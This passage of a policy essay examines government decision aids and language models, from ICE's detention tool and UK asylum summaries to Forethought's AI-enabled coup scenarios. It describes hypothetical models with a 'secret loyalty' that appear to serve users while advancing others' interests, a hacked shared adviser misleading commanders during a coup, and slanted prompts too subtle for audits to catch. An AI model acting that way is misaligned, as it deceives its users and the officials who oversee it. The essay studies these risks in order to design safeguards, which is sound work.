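France's 2019 justice reform makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban in March 2019. It accepted that profiling could lead to pressure on judges and encourage litigants to shop for a favorable court.

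The French ban protects judges from companies and litigants, but apparently not from their superiors. It concerns the reuse of published decisions, so it does not clearly prevent the justice system from analyzing its own files. A researcher who studied named French judges the way Wu compared 340 Beijing judges could be committing a crime. Without such studies, it would be harder for defendants to show that their sentences depended on who heard the case, and for the public to check whether a central tool had changed how judges decide.

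### Does a human in the decision restrain the tool?

Green thinks lawmakers rely far too heavily on human oversight. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people are poor at catching a tool's mistakes, so these policies make a flawed tool look acceptable without making it safer. They also let those who chose the tool shift the blame to those who use it. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, its suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use an unreliable system. Austria's employment service praised its tool as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

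Schmitz and Bryson reply to this kind of pessimism that AI does not have to make responsibility disappear. They argue that arrangements in which nobody answers for a decision, which they call "ethics sinks", result from choices about the technology and the institution. An agency can keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure staff can check whether a system works correctly. This is compatible with much of Green's argument, because Green objects to policies that assume, without checking, that the human can do the job.

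There is also evidence that some people oversee these tools well. Pittsburgh's hotline staff were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, and the Wisconsin bail judge did better than the tool. Catching errors is also only one reason to keep a human involved. An official can refuse to carry out an unlawful policy or tell a journalist about it, which experiments on accuracy do not measure. But this protection depends on the official disagreeing with the policy, and many of ICE's New York supervisors did not.

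Green proposes institutional oversight instead, under which an agency would have to justify a tool in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments may similarly use surveillance technology only after the council has discussed it in public and approved it. Initial approval would not have been enough for ICE, because its tool could still recommend release in 2013. Any such process would also have to cover later changes to a tool's settings.

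### Safeguards for each setting

Every safeguard constrains some settings and leaves others free.

| Safeguard | Settings it constrains | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Published cut-offs and change logs | Cut-offs, weights, permitted outputs | Change how staff record the input data |
| Consultation before changes | The same settings, before they take effect | Call the change a technical update |
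| Independent configurer | Everything inside the tool | Appraise staff on whether they follow it |
| Reasons for following and for departing | Duty to explain | Supply ready-made reasons |
| Alerts kept from those who control careers | Alert recipients, consequences | Rebuild the list from court statistics |

A public change log is the easiest of these to adopt. It would have revealed ICE's edit on the day it happened, a year before journalists did. Agencies object that people who know a cut-off can adjust their answers to stay below it. This is a reasonable concern for a questionnaire like Poland's, but less so for criminal records. An agency with this concern could keep some weights secret and still publish when it changed the tool, which outputs it added or removed, and how many recommendations changed as a result.

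Consultation gives opponents time to act, but it can delay urgent repairs. Nobody should have had to stay in jail while ICE collected comments on fixing its coding error about protection orders. Agencies could make urgent corrections immediately and consult afterwards. They would also have to seek out the views of people who rarely comment. Otherwise, they might respond most to those who expect to lose, as Medicare did over doctors' fees.

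Having an independent body configure a decision aid suits courts better than agencies. In New South Wales, a Judicial Commission runs the sentencing database, which keeps it out of ministers' control. But where an elected government may lawfully direct an agency's policy, letting an independent body set the cut-offs takes a political choice away from people voters can remove. For agencies, it may be better to let ministers choose the cut-off openly and have an independent auditor check that the software uses it.

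If officials had to give reasons for every decision, they would no longer save effort by following the tool, but the requirement would take a lot of time. If reasons take ten minutes to write and the benefits agency handles 40,000 late reports a year, officials would spend about 6,700 hours a year on them. Asking for reasons in a random 5 percent of cases would take about 330 hours. The sample would have to include overrides and acceptances at the same rate, because if officials had to explain every override but only one acceptance in twenty, following the tool would still be much easier. Ready-made text would also defeat the purpose, as in the Home Office's GPS tool, which drafted the reviewer's reasons.

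Keeping alerts from superiors is probably the most important safeguard for judges, because it removes most of the career risk of giving an unusual sentence. Alerts shown only to the judge can still catch typing errors. To catch someone like Daugherty, a separate disciplinary body could review whole caseloads, interview the judges who stand out, and pass a name to the court's leaders only after finding misconduct.

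## Could decision aids help a small group concentrate power?

Change logs, published cut-offs and restricted alerts protect people only while a government keeps them in place. A leader who wanted to escape elections or courts would have reason to remove them, and might also find decision aids useful. The argument that they are dangerous in such hands runs as follows:

1. A ruler needs many people to carry out orders.
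2. Those people can refuse, delay or soften the orders.
3. Decision aids make refusal visible and costly.
4. A few people can change the aids quickly and quietly.
5. A ruler who controls the aids therefore needs fewer willing people.

Researchers have defended parts of this argument, but most of them had in mind AI that does officials' jobs instead of advising them.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

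Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that this need spreads power through society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar point about the state, citing Lipsky's work on frontline officials to show that human judgment affects how the law applies, however rigid its wording.

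People sometimes refuse orders openly. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) gives the example of South Korean commanders whose refusals during the constitutional crisis of 2024 probably prevented something worse. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) describes American civil servants who resist quietly, by stalling a directive or misreading it on purpose, and others who don't know what the president wants. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues that the real limit on presidential power has always been practical.

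Fear of prosecution gives subordinates another reason to refuse. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, soldiers ordered by a president to assassinate a political rival would have a legal duty to disobey, even if the president were immune from prosecution.

Officials sometimes resist for bad reasons, as when Boston housing staff obstructed racial integration. But a ruler who wants to do something most officials find wrong has to deal with their resistance.

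### From replacing staff to advising them

Forethought's report on coups is mainly about AI replacing officials. If AI surpassed top human experts and a leader could make it loyal to one person, a head of state could dismiss employees who might refuse or expose an order. The report describes this as especially dangerous in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Forethought's policy paper raises the same concern, that nobody will be left to refuse once AI has taken over officials' work.

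Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, also assume that AI replaces workers. They wrote about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. They argue that changing the rules an AI system follows would be much simpler than firing and replacing tens of thousands of officials.

Applying these arguments to decision aids is an inference, because an official who receives advice is still in place and can refuse to follow it, and the aid can only make refusal less likely.

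Rozenshtein comes closest to making this inference explicitly. He imagines a language model trained on a president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Human officials would keep their jobs, but agencies would use the model to check every memo and recommendation against the president's predicted preferences. He presents this as a forecast, but it would need no technology beyond what existed in 2025. His nearest real example is DOGE, which used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. DOGE then asked staff what they had accomplished that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that software able to do this could also look for signs of disloyalty.

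A decision aid could reduce the number of willing people a ruler needs. Suppose an agency has 1,000 officials who each decide 40 cases a year, and a minister wants them to be harsher than most of them think right. Of these officials, 200 agree with the minister, 600 object mildly and 200 object strongly. If only those who agree apply the policy, it reaches 8,000 of the 40,000 cases.

The minister then has a decision aid recommend the harsh outcome, requires written reasons for every override and sends superiors a list of who overrode it. If this stops officials with mild objections from overriding, but not those with strong ones, 800 officials comply and the policy reaches 32,000 cases. The overrides identify the other 200 officials, so the minister can reassign their cases to the 800, who would then decide 50 cases a year each. The policy would then reach every case, though still only 200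 of the 1,000 officials would support it.

These results assume that most objections are mild. That is plausible for routine decisions about benefits, permits or detention, where each case seems minor and either outcome may be lawful. It is much less plausible for an order to arrest the legislature, because a commander who received that order would know what it meant, whatever the software recommended.

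### When everyone asks the same adviser

A shared decision aid could help with a coup by misleading people about what others will do. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, most of a country's military personnel rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The conspirators then take the main government buildings without serious opposition from within the military.

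Suppose 100 commanders all oppose a coup, but each will refuse to join only if at least 30 others refuse too. If they trust one another and talk, they learn that everyone is opposed, and they all refuse. But if each instead asks the same compromised adviser and hears that only five will refuse, they all comply.

This works only if commanders trust the system more than a phone call to a colleague, or have no time to call. A civilian agency could use the same method more slowly. An alert that 98 percent of their colleagues follow the recommendation might discourage officials from objecting, and they could not easily check the figure.

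### What language models add

ICE's edit changed one tool's recommendations for one kind of decision. A general-purpose language model can do many tasks in almost any agency, including summarizing a file, looking up policy, drafting a decision and reviewing somebody else's draft. If many agencies send their work through the same model, one standing instruction to that model could affect all of it.

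Schneier and Sanders warn that officials could redirect an automated welfare program toward one group "with a single prompt change", meaning a change to the model's written instructions. In a decision aid, the same change would affect what officials read before they decide. It might change only which facts come first, or how confidently the draft dismisses a claimant's explanation, while the recommendation stays the same.

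The center could also use a model to form positions on questions its leaders have never considered. According to Rozenshtein, even a president who cares about detail has time for only 20 or 30 major issues, and officials lower down handle the rest. A model of the president's preferences could predict what the president would want on a wetlands permit or the labeling of organic food. Its operators would occasionally check a sample of these predictions with the president. Officials would lose much of the freedom that comes from a leader's inattention. But some of the power would pass to the people who maintain the model, because an official could not tell the president's actual wishes from a guess or an invention.

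The company that develops the model also configures the decision aid. It decides what the model learns from and how it responds to instructions, before any agency adds its own. Schneier and Sanders point out that a few companies make these choices largely in secret, and that political leaders can threaten or reward those companies. Forethought's report also raises the possibility of a "secret loyalty", in which a model appears to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. In April 2025, Forethought considered this very hard to build into a prominent model unnoticed, but expected it to become easier as AI takes over AI development.

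### Asylum summaries in Britain

The UK Home Office already uses language models in individual cases. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's report from October 2026, found that two language model tools are used in every asylum decision. One searches the department's policy and information about the claimant's country, and the other summarizes the claimant's interview. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the search tool was available to all caseworkers who decide claims from July 2025, and that the summaries followed in April 2026. Both tools run on an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family.

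Neither tool is supposed to recommend an outcome. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them find information in interview records and policy. But a summary can influence a decision without recommending anything. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary the decision-maker reads. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office does not tell them AI wrote the summary.

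The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt. If the prompt included an instruction to begin with any inconsistencies in the claimant's story, every summary could be accurate and still make the claimant look dishonest. This instruction is hypothetical, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the prompt.

The Home Office's checks might not reveal a slant either. Its specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22 percent) failed, though the Home Office has not published the marking form that defines a failure. In a random sample of that size, the number of failures typically varies by about six by chance alone. If somebody introduced a slant that made another 2 percent of summaries fail, it would add about four failures to the sample, too few to distinguish from chance.

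There is no sign that anyone in Britain has used these tools to concentrate power. But their use shows that a government can put one model, running on one unpublished prompt, between claimants and the officials who decide their cases.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) report in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that the US agency that runs Medicare rewards companies for using AI to quickly reject requests for treatment the agency regards as wasteful. They add that an agency could equally use AI to approve necessary treatment faster. Inspecting the software alone would not reveal the agency's policy, because the agency sets it through what it pays for.

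### Can officials still refuse?

The strongest evidence against the argument is that people often ignore decision aids, as American judges did with their risk tools. But ICE officers, who lacked judges' protection, almost always followed advice to detain. A decision aid therefore extends the authority of a ruler who already controls jobs, appraisals or the assignment of cases, but does little to help a ruler steer judges whom nobody can dismiss. The ruler would first have to remove their protection, which is hard to do quietly.

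Refusing is also safer when many others refuse. If five of the 1,000 officials in the invented agency override the tool, a superior can question all five in a day. If 500 do, punishing them could bring the agency to a halt. But alerts normally go to superiors, so each of the 500 may believe they are alone. Publishing the total number of overrides, without names, would correct that belief and take little effort.

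Unlike an AI system, an official who signs decisions can go to prison for carrying out criminal orders. Keeping officials in their jobs therefore preserves a deterrent that fully replacing them with AI would remove. The deterrent may weaken if officials expect to defend themselves by saying they followed an approved tool.

### Would anyone notice a change?

ICE's edit is good evidence that whoever configures a decision aid can change it quickly, but weaker evidence that they can do so without being noticed, because every officer who used the tool could see that the release option was gone. A new weight or a reworded prompt would be harder to spot.

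Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) notes that insiders exposed many American scandals, including the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. It warns that AI systems will not expose wrongdoing by default, because their designers will build them to protect government secrets. Decision aids are less dangerous in this respect than AI systems that replace officials, because thousands of officials see what an aid produces and any of them could talk to a reporter.

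Software may make it easier to catch someone who configures it to steer decisions. Forethought's policy paper argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and automatically leave records that other AI systems can search. A minister who hints at a policy over lunch leaves no such record. But the records help only if someone outside the control of whoever configured the software can read them.

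### Slow institutions and fast settings

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI could transform society but expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. They think existing institutions need serious reform but are an important source of stability. Lawfare's article on the executive branch also concedes that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily, and that the most advanced AI has not yet fundamentally changed the American executive.

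Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a ruler could soon replace a civil service. It is less reassuring about tools that officials already use, because changing a tool can be much faster than introducing it. ICE took months to introduce its detention tool across the country, but its 2017 edit to the tool took effect in a day. Legislatures therefore have time to set rules before a tool is introduced, but much less time to respond to later changes.

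In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its level at that time, she would worry about a moderate concentration of power, which has historical precedents, but not very much about an extreme one. She mainly fears small groups that no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Decision aids do not eliminate that need, so by her reasoning they would contribute more to the moderate kind.

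### Control that people want

Central control can also stop local abuses. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less low-level corruption and better public services. Schneier and Sanders note that AI could help newly elected leaders carry out what voters chose. China's platforms can restrain corrupt court leaders as well as trial judges.

The central control that produces these benefits also creates the risk, so the benefits do not refute the argument. If a minister can stop 1,000 officials from favoring their friends by changing one setting, the minister's successor can use that setting against political opponents. The benefits also make it harder to object before the control is misused, since the first leader to centralize it may have good reasons and public support.

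Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could lose power without any group plotting to take it. They expect states to adopt AI because it is efficient and, if successfully controlled, does not take bribes or challenge orders on principle. Politicians may then depend on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. In that case, the leaders who configure officials' tools would themselves rely on AI, and it might be impossible to say which small group was in charge. This scenario is speculative and does not support the claim that decision aids favor a particular ruler.

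### AI that follows the law

Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many safeguards. It argues that safeguards still help because many people would try to seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity, and because other powerful groups may defend existing protections.

One proposal is to build AI that refuses illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that served the person giving the orders. The proposal covers AI agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. O'Keefe and colleagues would not require perfect obedience to every minor law, but give priority to core parts of criminal and constitutional law. They think the case is strongest where AI exercises government power. A government might have to show that an agent follows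 the law before using it for such work.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) evaluates the proposal and explains that it borrows from the law on human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer tells them. The idea could extend to decision aids. Unlike a points checklist, a language model might decline to draft a detention order that a statute forbids, or warn the caseworker that an instruction from headquarters conflicts with a court ruling.

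The main weakness of relying on law-following models as decision aids is that a leader can steer officials' discretion without ordering anything illegal. ICE officers could lawfully have detained many of the people they had been releasing, so a law-following model might well have followed an instruction to recommend detention for them. Punishing a government's critics through tax audits may be illegal as a pattern even if each audit has a valid basis, but a model that is given one file at a time cannot detect the pattern. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the related problem that laws written for humans may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale.

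A leader's lawyers could defeat this safeguard by writing an opinion that declares the order legal. An agency could also switch to a model without the restriction. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not stop the government from using Llama, because anyone can download and run it. And a developer could secretly train the model to make exceptions.

### Records for legislatures and courts

Forethought's policy paper proposes that the US government keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records. Software would automatically report suspicious behavior to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court that handles secret surveillance cases. Lawfare's article on the executive branch asks whether designers could make government AI comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders.

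Useful records of a decision aid would include every version of its prompt and settings, who changed them, and what officials decided before and after each change. Investigators could then find patterns of selective enforcement that aren't visible in any single file. But the same records would show which officials resisted. If agency leaders could search them by name, refusing would become riskier, even though the reform was meant to expose whoever configured the aid. To prevent this, the log could name the people who change the settings and replace other officials' names with codes that only the overseer can link to them.

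Agency leaders could defeat this safeguard by classifying the logs. Open Rights Group complains in *New report* (2026) that British officials routinely cite national security to avoid answering requests about AI in the immigration system. The supplier may be unable to provide the logs instead, because government contracts often forbid it to keep any data. A legislature controlled by the leader's party might also choose not to examine the logs, and an American president can veto a bill that requires them.

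In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes involving Congress earlier, by requiring its approval before the executive uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Like Green's proposed approval process, the requirement would have to cover later changes, including changes to a prompt.

### Several independent suppliers

Forethought's report recommends that governments use AI from several independent developers for military systems, so that one developer's secret loyalty cannot spread through all of them. The same approach could expose a slanted decision aid. Suppose an agency randomly assigns 10,000 similar cases to each of three suppliers' models. Two recommend detention in 50 percent of their cases and the third in 53 percent. With that many cases, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 percentage points between two models,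 so the third deserves investigation, although it might be the most accurate of the three.

Courts could go further and let each judge choose a model. Schneier and Sanders are open to independent judges selecting their own AI tools, but worry about one company's product becoming dominant throughout the judiciary. However, if judges choose their own tools, two defendants with similar cases might receive different sentences partly because their judges used different software. Courts that had adopted a shared tool to reduce such differences would lose some of that consistency.

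Using several suppliers protects against a dishonest developer, but not against a government that gives all of them the same instruction. A supplier would have to refuse, and the government could then switch suppliers or punish the company. The US Defense Department designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute that intensified debate over legal limits on the government's use of AI. On March 26, 2026, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. Without such protection from courts, a government could punish one company and expect the others to comply.
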